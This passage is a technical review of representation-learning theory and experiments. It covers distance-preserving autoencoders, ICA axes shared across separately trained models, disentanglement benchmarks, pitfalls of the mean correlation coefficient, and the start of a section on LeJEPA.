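Nelson and colleagues tested whether agreement improves as L falls by training pairs of autoencoders with two-coordinate representations on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. All linear layers were orthogonal, so they preserved distances. The decoder also had three nonlinear LeakyReLU steps, which multiply negative coordinates by a number α and leave positive ones alone. Each step multiplies distances by at least α, so 1+L is at most 1/α³. The decoder is linear and L is 0 when α = 1, while α = 0 gives an ordinary ReLU network with no limit on L.

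They used six values of α (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 1) with ten random seeds each, which gave 60 pairs. They removed 11 pairs in which at least one autoencoder reconstructed the digits poorly, judged by a cutoff taken from the runs with α = 0.9. For the other 49 pairs, they fitted the best rigid map between the two representations and recorded the average remaining error. They also measured how much each decoder stretched or shrank small steps in ten random directions at 1,000 points.

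The remaining error fell towards 0 as the measured L fell towards 0. The pattern was similar whether they averaged L over the points or took the largest value. It also appeared when they trained a separate model for each digit, in 180 runs of which they removed five. The disagreement at larger L is therefore less likely to come from clusters of different digits swapping places.

The trend matches the theorem's prediction, but the experiment is a weak test of the formula. Even α = 0.9 allows L to reach 0.37, where the bound exceeds the diameter of the representation. The fitted curve was a√(L + L²) + b, which has two free constants and a slightly different expression under the root than the theorem's. The main plot also shows average values of L and the error, whereas the theorem concerns their largest values. Averages fit better with the approach of Buchholz and Schölkopf, who bound an average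 error by an average distortion.

Principal component analysis already explains the agreement at α = 1, one end of the curve. There the whole autoencoder is linear, with orthogonal layers, and the best it can do is project the images onto their two main directions of variation. Two autoencoders that do this differ only by an orthogonal map. Lowering α raises L but also makes the networks more nonlinear, and more nonlinear networks may disagree for other reasons, such as training that stops at different local minima.

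### Whether ordinary training keeps L small

Nelson and colleagues argue that common training methods push networks towards small L. They cite work on "dynamical isometry", a state in which the singular values of a network's Jacobian are all close to 1. According to this work, weight decay (a penalty on large weights), residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output) and some normalization methods for image generators encourage this state. In autoencoders they trained with weight decay for another experiment, the singular values of the decoder's Jacobian were of similar size, except for those of inactive coordinates. They think the similarity is probably due to high weight decay.

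A small experiment by Buchholz and Schölkopf also supports this. They took points from a two-dimensional Gaussian and rotated each one about the center by an angle that depended on its distance from the center. This twist hardly changed the distribution of the points. They then initialized a variational autoencoder at a solution that contained the twist. Training removed it, and the autoencoder ended at an orthogonal map of the data.

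However, the theorem requires much more than singular values "close to 1". For the three-dimensional bound to fall below Δ, every singular value at every point would have to lie between about 0.9986 and 1.0014, and none of this evidence suggests that training brings them that close.

Horan and colleagues also found a case in which ordinary training did not preserve distances even roughly. For pairs of similar cat pictures, the correlation between the distance separating the images and the distance separating their representations was 0.68 for their own method. It was only 0.12 for the autoencoder that had failed to recover pose and fur color, although that autoencoder reconstructed the pictures well. This was one architecture on one set of images, but it is a reason to check that L is small rather than assume it.

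Checking whether the decoder nearly preserves distances is difficult, and Nelson and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. Ten random directions are likely to include one close to the direction of greatest stretch in two dimensions, but random directions almost always miss it in hundreds of dimensions, so one would have to compute the extreme singular values of the Jacobian. Even those values describe the decoder only at the points tested, while the theorem needs a bound that holds everywhere. Fitting a rotation between two trained encoders and measuring the remaining error is much easier.

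## Whitening and ICA applied to separately trained models (2023 to 2026)

Fitting a rotation between two encoders requires knowing which vector in the second representation corresponds to each vector in the first. ICA picks axes in each representation separately. If the two sets of axes match, these pairs are needed only to find the order and signs of the axes.

### Matching axes across languages

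*Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2023) applied ICA to word embeddings, which give each word a single vector. The paper used 300-dimensional vectors for 50,000 words in each of seven languages: English, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Hindi, Chinese and Japanese. A program called fastText had learned each language's vectors from separate text, so theorems about two runs on the same data don't apply.

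Yamagiwa and colleagues whitened each language's vectors, ran FastICA with the log cosh contrast, and flipped axes where necessary to make every skewness (the average cube) positive. They used dictionaries only to match axes between languages. For English and Spanish, they computed a 300 × 300 table of correlations between the two languages' axes from 11,965 translation pairs. They then paired the two most strongly correlated axes, set them aside, and repeated this until none were left.

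The matched ICA axes were clearly correlated, while most unmatched pairs had correlations near 0. Principal components matched much less well. Some of the shared axes had an obvious meaning, such as first names, ships and the sea, countries, plants or meals. The same procedure matched axes between fastText and BERT, and among five image networks run on 100,000 photographs. These plots show only the 100 best-matched axes, so they are little evidence about the rest.

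Yamagiwa and colleagues tested translation using all 300 axes. For each of 1,500 English words, they found the word with the nearest vector in another language and checked whether it was a correct translation. They then repeated the test after multiplying each language's vectors by its own random matrix, which rotated and stretched them. The table gives averages over Spanish, French, German, Italian and Russian.

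| Method | What the translation pairs determine | Original vectors | After random linear maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | The whole matrix | 84.7% | 55.3% |
| Best orthogonal map | The rotation | 85.0% | 18.7% |
| ICA | The order of the axes | 19.5% | 18.6% |
| Principal components | The order of the axes | 0.9% | 0.6% |

In theory, whitening and ICA cancel any invertible linear map, and the ICA score hardly changed. With tens of thousands of words to choose from, ICA's 19% is far above chance, so many of the axes must correspond. But least squares reached 85% on the same vectors, so ICA missed much of the linear relation between the languages. ICA was comparable only to the orthogonal map, and only after a stretching that no orthogonal map can undo, although Yamagiwa and colleagues describe it as comparable to the supervised methods.

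On a second collection of vectors, MUSE, ICA scored 43.3% both before and after the random maps. Yamagiwa and colleagues think the score was higher because MUSE's languages were already aligned with one another. This seems unlikely, because the random maps destroyed that alignment and the score stayed the same. A difference in the vectors themselves, perhaps from the training text, would explain the higher score better.

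Li, Matsuda and Yanaka (2024), in *Exploring Intra and Inter-language Consistency in Embeddings with ICA*, tested whether repeated runs of ICA find the same axes within a single language. They ran FastICA ten times on the fastText vectors for English, Japanese and Chinese and grouped the resulting axes into 300 clusters per language. They scored the quality of each cluster as the average absolute correlation between its axes minus their average correlation with axes outside it. A cluster whose axis reappears in every run scores close to 1.

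Only 118 English, 104 Chinese and 64 Japanese clusters scored above 0.8, so more than 60% of the English axes and almost 80% of the Japanese ones did not reproduce reliably even within one language. Li and colleagues then took 118 axes per language and tested which were significantly related across languages. They found 26 groups with an axis from all three languages and 21 with axes from two. Some axes are shared across languages, but there seem to be far fewer than 300.

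### From near-linear agreement to near-equal axes

Nelson and colleagues prove when two encoders must end up with nearly the same ICA axes. Suppose that f and f′ have mean zero and that, for some invertible matrix A,

‖f(x) − Af′(x)‖ ≤ ε

for almost every input x. Their Theorem 2 states that, after whitening and ICA, some signed permutation brings the two outputs within

ε′ = Kε + K′ε²

of each other. K and K′ depend on the encoders and the contrast but not on ε.

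The first half of the proof concerns whitening, which would leave only a rotation between f and f′ if the linear relation were exact. When the error is at most ε, we can compare f with Af′, because the whitened version of Af′ is a rotation of the whitened f′. We assume that every vector in f and Af′ has length at most a, and that every eigenvalue of both covariance matrices is at least λ.

1. The two covariance matrices differ by at most 2aε, because each is an average of products of vectors no longer than a.
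2. The two whitening matrices differ by at most aε/λ^(3/2). The power of λ appears because an inverse square root changes quickly near 0.
3. The whitened vectors therefore differ by at most Cε, where C = λ^(−1/2)(1 + a²/λ).

The 1 in the brackets accounts for the original error, which whitening stretches. The term a²/λ accounts for the slightly different whitening matrix.

The second half concerns the contrast. ICA scores a rotation by averaging a function J over the inputs and summing over the coordinates. Let L₁ and L₂ bound the sizes of J's first and second derivatives, let R be the length of the longest whitened vector, and let b = Cε. The gradient of the total score is 0 at the rotation that ICA chooses for the first encoder. Moving every whitened vector by at most b changes this gradient by at most (L₂(R + b) + √D·L₁)b. If the score curves downwards at a rate of at least μ in every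 direction of rotation, turning the axes by about that amount divided by μ makes the gradient 0 again.

The implicit function theorem makes this precise, provided that the peak stays curved while the error grows from 0 to its full size. The second encoder then has a stationary point (a rotation where the gradient is 0) at which its outputs differ from the first encoder's by at most

R(L₂(R + b) + √D·L₁)b/μ + b.

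The first term comes from turning the axes. The second is the error that was already in the whitened vectors.

Substituting b = Cε gives

K = C + CR(L₂R + √D·L₁)/μ and K′ = L₂C²R/μ.

Nelson and colleagues' published K lacks the first C because their last step drops the additive term b. Their version can't be quite right, since it would imply that a very sharp peak removes the whitening error entirely. Restoring the missing term keeps the form of the formula for ε′ and at most doubles K, because the curvature μ can't exceed L₂R² + √D·L₁R.

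### What makes the bound loose

K grows when an encoder has directions with little variance, because C contains λ^(−3/2).

In the published formula, it also grows when A stretches some directions much more than others, because the singular values of A enter through a worst-case estimate of the covariance of Af′. For small ε we don't need that estimate, because Af′ is close to f, whose covariance eigenvalues are all at least λ. A badly conditioned A is still a bad sign, because it can occur only if at least one of the two encoders has very unequal variances, and then λ is small compared with a².

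Finally, K grows when the peak is flat. For a rotation that mixes two independent components, the curvature is, up to sign, the sum of one number for each component, E[s g(s)] − E[g′(s)]. FastICA can find a component only if this number isn't 0, and for a Gaussian it is 0. A single pair of nearly Gaussian components therefore makes μ small and loosens the bound for every axis, even those that the data determine sharply. Li and colleagues found that some axes returned in every run and others didn't, which suggests that a separate bound for each axis would be more useful.

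For the white square, suppose position and size are independent and uniformly distributed between −√3 and √3, so each has a standard deviation of 1. Then λ = 1, the longest vector has length √6, and C = 7. For log cosh, L₁ and L₂ are both 1, and the curvature is about 0.25. This gives K ≈ 270, so a mismatch of 0.001 between two encoders could grow to at most 0.27.

K is much larger for wide networks. With 768 coordinates, a² is at least 768λ and R is at least √768, so K is at least 1.2 million divided by μ√λ when ICA uses log cosh. It is larger still with kurtosis, because the derivatives of y⁴ grow with the length of the vectors. This bound, like the one for hidden layers, guarantees that the error goes to zero as ε does, but it is far too loose to predict how well two real networks will agree.

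### One clear maximum is enough

The proof does not require the components to be independent. Suppose the whitened representations satisfy z = Uz′ exactly. Then a rotation V gets the same score on z as VU gets on z′, because Vz and VUz′ are the same vectors. So V maximizes the score on z exactly when VU maximizes it on z′, whatever the distribution of the data.

In Comon's theorem, independence ensures a single best set of axes, up to order and signs. Some distributions without independent coordinates have one too. Suppose three-quarters of the pictures show the white square exactly as in the reference picture. In each of the rest, the square has moved left or right by a fixed amount, or grown or shrunk by a fixed amount, with all four changes equally common. Position and size are then uncorrelated but dependent, because a change in one rules out a change in the other, and no rotation makes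 the coordinates independent.

After scaling both to variance 1 and rotating by θ, the summed absolute kurtosis is

6 + 4 cos 4θ.

It falls from 10 at the axes of position and size to 2 at 45 degrees. ICA would therefore find the same axes from every encoder that represents these pictures up to an invertible linear map, even though it wrongly assumes that the components are independent.

If half of the pictures show a change instead of a quarter, the score becomes 2|cos 4θ|, which has equally high peaks at 0 and 45 degrees. Even a tiny difference between two encoders could then determine which peak is higher, so the highest peak needs a margin over the others. Moving every whitened vector by at most b changes the score of any rotation by at most √D·L₁b. If the first encoder's highest peak exceeds the score of every rotation outside its neighborhood by more than 2√D·L₁b, the second encoder's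 highest peak must lie in the corresponding neighborhood.

ICA works on word embeddings even though their components are not exactly independent. Oyama, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings*, measured the average of s_i²s_j² for pairs of ICA axes. This average equals 1 for independent axes with variance 1. It was 1.93 for an axis about dishes and an axis about beer, and 2.32 for axes about DNA and acids, since words such as "ribose" have large values on both. It was close to 1 for unrelated pairs.

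The dependence is weaker than it appears from these numbers, because a few words have very large values on each axis. The English axes that Yamagiwa and colleagues found had a median excess kurtosis of about 30. For two such axes, an average of 2 corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.03 between the squares. Comon's theorem still doesn't apply, but Theorem 2 requires only a sharp and unrivaled peak.

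### When FastICA stops somewhere else

Theorem 2 of Nelson and colleagues arguably assumes much of what it is supposed to prove, because it requires that all optima of a single ICA problem differ only by a signed permutation. Without this assumption, the proof shows that the second encoder's ICA problem has a stationary point near the first encoder's axes, but not that FastICA reaches it.

The objection is fair, but the assumption is still useful because it concerns only one encoder, so an analyst can partly test it by running ICA on that encoder from many starting points. If the runs keep finding the same axes, the theorem predicts that a second encoder will have them too, even one that hasn't been trained yet, as long as it is close enough to a linear map of the first.

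In the experiments of Li and colleagues, most axes failed this test. Results are better with few components. *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance* (Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues, 2026) applied ICA to the outputs of 25 current text-embedding models. Eight fits with 32 components from different random starts gave strongly correlated main directions. With many more components, ICA gave no clear signal or failed to converge, which Myntti and colleagues attribute to their small and homogeneous datasets. Keeping only 32 components also discards the directions with less variance, which can itself create a mismatch between two encoders.

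ICA is harder still to fit to the hidden layers of language models. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) ran FastICA on a million vectors from each of the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small, and it converged on only two layers. Dividing every vector by its length first, which limits the influence of a few extremely long vectors, raised this number to eight. Counting a layer as converged once about 95% of its axes had settled raised it to ten.

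Convergence means that the axes have stopped turning, but another run might stop at different axes. Dividing each vector by its length preserves the relation between two encoders that differ by a rotation, because rotations don't change lengths. If the encoders differ by a general linear map, the rescaled vectors are no longer linearly related. The division helps Liu and Han get FastICA to converge, but it can damage the agreement that Theorem 2 depends on.

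### Agreement between trained networks

Nelson and colleagues measured agreement within four pairs of networks. One pair was two copies of Pythia-160M, a small language model, from separate training runs. Two pairs were masked autoencoders, and in one of these the models differed in size. The fourth pair was two ResNet-18 image classifiers. For the language models and classifiers they used the last hidden layer, and for the autoencoders they averaged the vectors of all patches in an image. They compared four ways of mapping one representation onto the other.

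The first allows only a signed permutation. Given a score for every pair of coordinates, the Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total in roughly D³ steps, instead of trying all D! pairings. Pairing the best match first, as Yamagiwa and colleagues did, can give a lower total. Suppose one encoder's first coordinate has correlations of 0.9 and 0.8 with the other encoder's two coordinates, and its second coordinate has correlations of 0.8 and 0.1 with them. Taking the 0.9 first leaves only the 0.1, for a total of 1.0, while the Hungarian algorithm finds 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6.

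The second allows a rigid map and a change of overall scale. The Procrustes method finds the best orthogonal matrix in one step. For centered representations, the average squared distance between f and Qf′ is

E‖f‖² + E‖f′‖² − 2E[fᵀQf′],

so only the last term depends on Q. If the matrix E[f f′ᵀ] has the singular value decomposition PSTᵀ, where P and T are orthogonal and S is diagonal, then this term is largest for Q = PTᵀ.

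The third method fits an unrestricted linear map by least squares. The fourth runs FastICA on each representation separately, keeping all components, and then matches the axes with the Hungarian algorithm. The errors in the table are average distances after alignment, divided by the largest distance between any two vectors in the representation.

| Pair | Permutation | Rigid | Linear | ICA | Gap between permutation and rigid that ICA closes |
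|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, two runs | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 25% |
| Masked autoencoders, first pair | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.036 | 0.145 | 59% |
| Masked autoencoders, second pair | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.048 | 0.175 | 38% |
| ResNet-18, two runs | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 | 0.312 | 40% |

ICA brought every pair of networks closer together than reordering the original coordinates did, even though it chose each network's axes without using the other network. This supports the idea that separately trained networks share some of their ICA axes. In three of the four pairs, however, ICA closed less than half of the gap, and for Pythia it lowered the error only from 0.219 to 0.202.

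The linear and rigid columns fit the theory less well than Nelson and colleagues suggest. By the theorem of Roeder and colleagues, two language models with equal predictions should agree up to a linear map in this layer. Nelson and colleagues call Pythia's linear alignment excellent, but its linear error is about three times that of the autoencoders, and only 13% lower than its error with a rigid map. The autoencoders should agree up to a rigid map if their decoders nearly preserve distances, yet using a general linear map instead reduced their error by 67% and 54%. They therefore seem to differ by considerable stretching as well as a rotation.

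Unequal predictions could explain the Pythia result, since two runs of a small model don't give the same probabilities. Even nearly equal probabilities don't guarantee similar representations. The autoencoders may also have had an advantage, because averaging over all patches of an image can remove details on which two runs disagree. Dividing by the largest distance also makes rows harder to compare, because a single outlying vector lowers every error in its row.

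All the errors were measured on the same inputs used to fit the maps, and those inputs came from the networks' training data. Fitted maps have lower error on such inputs than they would on new ones, especially when they have many free parameters, as linear maps and rotations between wide representations do. ICA benefits less from this because it uses the paired inputs only to match the axes. The percentages in the last column may therefore be somewhat too low.

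The ICA errors may not be comparable with the others, because ICA produces whitened coordinates while the other three methods work with the original ones. Nelson and colleagues describe the errors as distances in the model's own representation space, which suggests that they converted the matched ICA coordinates back. If so, the four columns are comparable, but the ICA map includes the whitening and can stretch directions, so its natural limit is the linear error instead of the rigid one. Measured against that limit, ICA closed 19% of the gap for Pythia, 32% and 25% for the autoencoders, and 34% for ResNet-18. If they compared whitened coordinates directly, noise in the weakest directions counted as much as the strongest signal, and the ICA column can't be compared with the others.

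The remaining gap has at least two possible explanations. The networks may not share a set of clear maxima of the ICA objective, or their objectives may be nearly identical and FastICA may have stopped at different maxima. Repeated ICA runs on a single network would help to distinguish these explanations, but the comparison doesn't include any.

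## Whether the axes found by ICA are the true factors

ICA can find the same axes in every training run without finding the factors that generated the data. Suppose the white square tends to be larger in pictures where it lies further to the right, so that position and size have a correlation of 0.6. Whitened coordinates are uncorrelated, so no rotation of them can return both position and size. If the ICA score has one clear peak, every run ends at the same pair of axes, and at least one of those axes matches neither position nor size.

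Locatello and colleagues proved that unlabeled data alone cannot determine whether the axes are the true factors, so anyone who concludes that they are must assume something about how the data arose.

### Treating the true process as a second autoencoder

Nelson and colleagues give one sufficient set of assumptions in their Theorem 3. Each image is x = g(u), where u is the vector of true factors, and:

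- the factors are independent and non-Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 1;
- g is smooth, never gives the same image for two different sets of factors, and changes small distances by a factor of at most 1+δ;
- an autoencoder with as many coordinates as there are factors reconstructs every image perfectly.

The theorem also requires the autoencoder's decoder to nearly preserve distances. Under these conditions, the representation is close to a rigid map of u, and after whitening and ICA each coordinate is close to one true factor, up to order and sign.

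The proof reuses the argument for two autoencoders, with the true process in place of one of them. Because reconstruction is perfect, the decoder's output equals g(u), so the representation must be close to a rigid map of u. The coordinates of u are independent, so the ICA axes of u are the factors. By Theorem 2, the ICA axes of the representation are nearly the same.

A masked autoencoder can't achieve perfect reconstruction, but agreement between runs doesn't require it. The factors must also fill a convex set. Independent factors that each vary over an interval together fill a box, which is convex. A factor such as an object's shape takes only a few separate values, so a set that includes it isn't convex.

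Other assumptions about g can replace the assumption that it nearly preserves distances. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) assumes that changes in different factors move the image in perpendicular directions, and argues that this also reduces the problem to linear ICA. It presents the result as a challenge to the impossibility theorem, but the two are compatible because the theorem makes no such assumption. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) likewise relies on properties of g rather than on how the factors are distributed.

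### When a moving square preserves distances

In *Image manifolds which are isometric to Euclidean space*, Donoho and Grimes asked which families of images satisfy such a condition, and studied images of, for example, a black disk at different positions on a white background. Nelson and colleagues use a white square on a black background, with its center at horizontal position p and sides of length 2r.

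The distance between two pictures is the square root of their summed squared differences in brightness. With perfectly sharp edges, a small shift h changes an area proportional to h, so the distance grows like √h and g isn't smooth. We therefore blur the edges slightly, with a Gaussian of width σ. A shift now changes the picture only near the left and right edges, whose total length is 4r, and the squared distance is about

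2rh²/(√π σ).

For a fixed r, the distance is therefore the same multiple of h wherever the square is. A constant multiple only changes the units, so g preserves distances.

This is no longer true if the size r changes too, because every small change in position or size moves the picture by a distance proportional to √r. For example, shifting a square with r = 0.4 moves the picture twice as far as the same shift of a square with r = 0.1. Measuring size in other units would not fix this. It would only correct for a separate difference, which is that increasing r by h moves all four edges outward and so gives twice the squared distance of a shift by h. Changes in size and position are still perpendicular, since their effects have opposite signs at the left edge and the same sign at the right edge.

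No choice of units can remove this, because the surface formed by the pictures is curved, like part of a sphere. If r ranges from R₀ to R, the best overall scale gives

1+δ = (R/R₀)^(1/4),

which is 1.41 for a fourfold range of sizes. Theorem 3 still applies, but its error bound is the one for hidden layers, with the larger of δ and L in place of L. If the square can also move vertically, there are three factors, and the limit of about 0.0014 for an informative bound allows the largest square to be at most 0.6% wider than the smallest. The example makes it plausible that simple motions nearly preserve distances, but the theorem gives no useful guarantee even for these pictures once the size varies noticeably.

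There is some evidence that the property helps in practice. Horan and colleagues found that encouraging autoencoders to preserve small distances helped them recover the true factors.

### Four sets of images with known factors

Nelson and colleagues tested whether ICA recovers the factors from a plain autoencoder. They followed the procedure in *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* (Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues, 2023), which uses four sets of images: simple rendered objects (Shapes3D), photographs of a robot arm (MPI3D), and renderings of a living room (Falcor3D) and a kitchen (Isaac3D).

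Hsu and colleagues score a representation in three ways. Two of the scores use N_ij, the fraction of factor i's entropy that knowing coordinate j removes.

Modularity measures whether each coordinate carries information about only one factor. One divides each coordinate's largest N_ij by the sum of its N_ij over all factors, averages these ratios over coordinates, and rescales the average so that 1 is perfect and 0 means every coordinate carries equal information about all factors. Suppose one coordinate has N = 0.8 for the square's position and 0.2 for its size, while another carries information only about size. The ratios are 0.8 and 1, their average is 0.9, and the modularity is (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.8.

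Compactness uses the same calculation with factors and coordinates swapped, so it is high when each factor appears in only one coordinate. Explicitness measures how well a linear function of all the coordinates predicts each factor. An invertible linear map can't change explicitness, so ICA should affect only the other two scores.

The table shows modularity, which Hsu and colleagues consider the most important of the three. The fourth column gives the best result among β-VAE, β-TCVAE and BioAE, three methods designed for disentanglement. QLAE is Hsu and colleagues' own autoencoder, which rounds each coordinate to one of ten learned values and uses unusually strong weight decay.

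| Images | Plain autoencoder | With ICA | Best of three specialized methods | QLAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 0.36 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| MPI3D | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Falcor3D | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Isaac3D | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

ICA more than doubled modularity on Shapes3D and raised it by more than half on the two rendered rooms. Compactness also rose, for example from 0.18 to 0.42 on Shapes3D. The autoencoder therefore already encoded much of the information about the factors almost linearly, and ICA found better axes for it.

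On MPI3D the gain was 0.02, well within the standard error of 0.12. Low explicitness may explain part of the failure, since it was 1.00 on Shapes3D but 0.66 on MPI3D. Many of the MPI3D factors therefore weren't linear functions of the representation, and no rotation could have isolated them. But explicitness was also below 1 on Falcor3D (0.75) and Isaac3D (0.80), where ICA helped, so it can't be the whole explanation.

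QLAE scored higher on all four sets than the method of Nelson and colleagues, who describe their results as state-of-the-art but leave QLAE out of their main comparison. QLAE may have an advantage on these tests, though. Hsu and colleagues, who designed it, worry that it suits the benchmarks too well, since the true factors take discrete values, as QLAE's coordinates do. They also say that they don't understand why it works so well. Without its strong weight decay, QLAE's modularity on Shapes3D fell from 0.95 to 0.69. Nelson and colleagues also rely on weight decay, to keep their decoder close to distance-preserving, so the two methods may have more in common than their designs suggest.

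The experiment departs from Theorem 3 in several ways. The factors are discrete, and the autoencoders had twice as many coordinates as factors, so many coordinates were inactive. Whitening would have amplified the noise in those coordinates, and dropping them first would have required tuning a cutoff, so Nelson and colleagues ran FastICA without whitening. They argue that this made little difference because the decoder responded about equally strongly to all the active coordinates. But equal responses don't imply equal variances, and FastICA's update is derived for white data.

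They also used the true factors to choose the weight decay and when to stop training. The other methods had the same advantage, so the comparison is fair, but someone with only unlabeled images couldn't choose these settings this way and should expect lower scores.

### Cells under a microscope

With real data nobody knows the true factors, so Nelson and colleagues tested whether ICA axes are useful for a task. They used OpenPhenom, a large masked autoencoder trained on microscope images of stained cells. The task was to distinguish untreated cells from cells in which researchers had disrupted a gene with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. This is difficult because images also differ for technical reasons, such as which plate (a tray of many small wells) held the cells.

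They compared four versions of the representation: the original, one whitened along its principal components, the whitened version rotated by ICA, and the whitened version rotated at random. They trained a classifier on some plates and tested it on others. They describe the split inconsistently, giving the training set as 80% of the plates in one description and a single plate in the other. The score is the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen treated image above a randomly chosen untreated one, so guessing gives 0.5.

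| Disrupted gene | Original | Whitened | Whitened + ICA | Whitened + random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CYP11B1 | 0.663 | 0.692 | 0.709 | 0.678 |
| EIF3H | 0.682 | 0.724 | 0.749 | 0.725 |
| HCK | 0.670 | 0.693 | 0.711 | 0.668 |
| MTOR | 0.663 | 0.690 | 0.705 | 0.679 |
| PLK1 | 0.803 | 0.811 | 0.815 | 0.792 |
| SRC | 0.660 | 0.694 | 0.706 | 0.676 |

The scores depend on the choice of classifier, which was an ensemble of decision trees. Each split in a tree compares one coordinate with a threshold. If size has its own coordinate, a tree can separate large white squares from small ones with a single split. After a rotation by 45 degrees, the boundary is diagonal, and the tree has to approximate it with a staircase of many splits, each fitted to fewer examples. A classifier that treats all directions alike, such as a linear one with a penalty on squared weights, would score the same on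 all three whitened versions.

This makes the random rotation a good control, because any difference between it and the ICA version must come from the axes. ICA scored higher for all six genes, by 0.023 to 0.043, with standard errors of at most 0.012. Its axes therefore align better with the effects of disrupting these genes than random axes do. On average, the principal components already provided almost half of this advantage, and for PLK1, ICA scored only 0.004 higher than they did.

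The trees also relied on fewer coordinates after ICA. Nelson and colleagues compared classification using the most useful quarter of the coordinates with classification using the rest. The top quarter scored 39% higher after ICA, 33% higher after whitening alone, 29% higher after a random rotation and 16% higher in the original representation.

They conclude that ICA separates biological from technical variation, but the evidence is indirect. Such a separation would be expected to improve results on new plates, but so would axes that only made the biological effect easier for trees to find. A direct test would check whether the coordinates that predict the plate differ from those that predict the treatment. Theorem 3 can't establish the separation either, because OpenPhenom is a masked autoencoder and doesn't reconstruct its images perfectly.

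### How the scores can mislead

Even when researchers know the true factors, a high score doesn't always mean that an encoder has recovered them. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 62 papers published between 2020 and 2025. The most common score, used in 25 of them, was the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). *CausalVerse* (2025), a benchmark of simulated scenes, gives the usual definition. One computes the absolute correlation between every factor and every coordinate, pairs each factor with a different coordinate so that the sum of the paired correlations is as large as possible, and averages those correlations. The MCC is 1 if the encoder recovers the factors up to order, sign and scale.

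An encoder can mix the factors completely and still have an MCC well above 0. If it rotates two uncorrelated factors by 45 degrees, each output has an absolute correlation of 0.71 with each factor, so the MCC is 0.71, which is the lowest value any rotation of two factors can give.

Correlated factors can push the score much higher. Suppose an encoder returns (p + 0.9s, 0.9p + s), where p and s have variance 1 and correlation ρ. By a formula that Joshi and colleagues derive, each paired correlation is

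(1 + 0.9ρ)/√(1.81 + 1.8ρ).

The same encoder has an MCC of 0.74 when ρ = 0, 0.98 when ρ = 0.9 and 0.44 when ρ = −0.9. A reader who saw only the result for ρ = 0.9 would conclude that the encoder had separated the factors almost perfectly.

Chance correlations also raise the MCC when there are few inputs. With m coordinates and n inputs, the largest of the m accidental correlations available to each factor averages roughly √(2 log m / n). Joshi and colleagues report an MCC of 0.83 for pure noise when m/n = 0.5, and warn against using the score when m/n is above 0.1.

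The figure of 0.83 seems too high. With 10 coordinates and 20 inputs, the largest of ten chance correlations averages only about 0.4, and a one-to-one pairing can't average more than that. Joshi and colleagues attribute the figure to heavy tails, but sample correlations can't exceed 1 and have lighter tails than a Gaussian. Four inputs would give about 0.83, so they may have computed the score on only the fifth of the data that they set aside for testing other metrics. Chance correlations can still inflate the score, particularly for language models with thousands of coordinates and a few hundred labeled inputs.

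The MCC can also be too low. An encoder might record an object's orientation as a sine and a cosine, which together determine the angle. The MCC pairs the angle with only one of them and ignores the other. In Joshi and colleagues' tests, the score fell from about 0.85 with two coordinates per factor to about 0.65 with ten, even though the factors remained fully recoverable.

Papers don't all compute the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) the same way. Joshi and colleagues average over matched pairs only, so an encoder that keeps just one factor out of ten scores 1. Dividing by the number of factors would give 0.1. *Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (2026) takes, for each factor, the largest share of variance that a small neural network can explain from one coordinate, and lets several factors use the same coordinate. For two Gaussian factors rotated by 45 degrees, this version gives 0.5, while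 the usual mean absolute correlation gives 0.71.

Other scores have different weaknesses. R² is the share of a factor's variance that a fitted function of all coordinates explains. It stays near 0 for random encoders when measured on new inputs, but a linear R² is the same for every invertible linear map of the factors, so it gives no information about the axes. The DCI framework's disentanglement score measures how far each coordinate is important for predicting only one factor. For a linear mixture of the factors, it rose from about 0.42 to 0.80 when the number of coordinates per factor grew from 1.5 to 10. It is reasonable to match the score to the claim. For example, *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) uses the MCC for single factors and R² for the subspace they span.

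A harder problem is that the list of true factors may not be unique. In Joshi and colleagues' electrical circuit, the temperature determines the resistance, and the current times the resistance gives the voltage. An encoder that returns only temperature and current therefore captures everything, but none of the scores they tested accounts for the voltage being redundant.

The image experiments avoid some of these problems. Hsu and colleagues' procedure uses 10,000 inputs for at most a few dozen coordinates, so chance can't have inflated the modularity scores much. Neither can correlated factors, because the benchmarks vary their factors independently. But modularity doesn't measure whether factors were lost, and a representation that records only the square's size has a modularity of 1, so modularity has to be read together with explicitness.

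Joshi and colleagues recommend always reporting a random encoder's score for comparison. A random rotation of the representation being tested is a stricter baseline for a claim about axes, because it keeps all the information. Nelson and colleagues include this baseline for the microscope images but not for the four datasets with known factors.

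## Representations whose axes ICA cannot settle

Two encoders can agree up to a linear map even when ICA cannot find axes they share. This happens when the representation has the same Gaussian distribution in every direction, because all rotations then score the same. It also happens when the representation holds more factors than coordinates, because ICA then has too few axes to give each factor its own.

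### Encoders trained to have Gaussian outputs

A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) learns from pairs of related inputs, such as two crops of one photograph. Training pulls the two vectors of a pair together. An encoder could satisfy this by giving every input the same vector, so training also has to prevent such a collapse. Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, prevent it by pushing the representation towards an isotropic Gaussian, which has variance 1 in every direction and no correlations. They trained encoders of up to nearly a billion parameters with the loss

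average of ‖f(x) − m‖² + λ·SIGReg,

where m is the mean vector over all views of the same image and λ sets the balance. SIGReg projects a batch of vectors onto many random directions. For each direction, it measures how far the characteristic function of the projections is from that of a standard Gaussian. If the projections onto all directions are standard Gaussian, the whole distribution is an isotropic Gaussian.

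Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, prove that such training can recover the true factors up to an orthogonal map. They assume that:

- the n factors u are independent standard Gaussians, and each image determines its factors;
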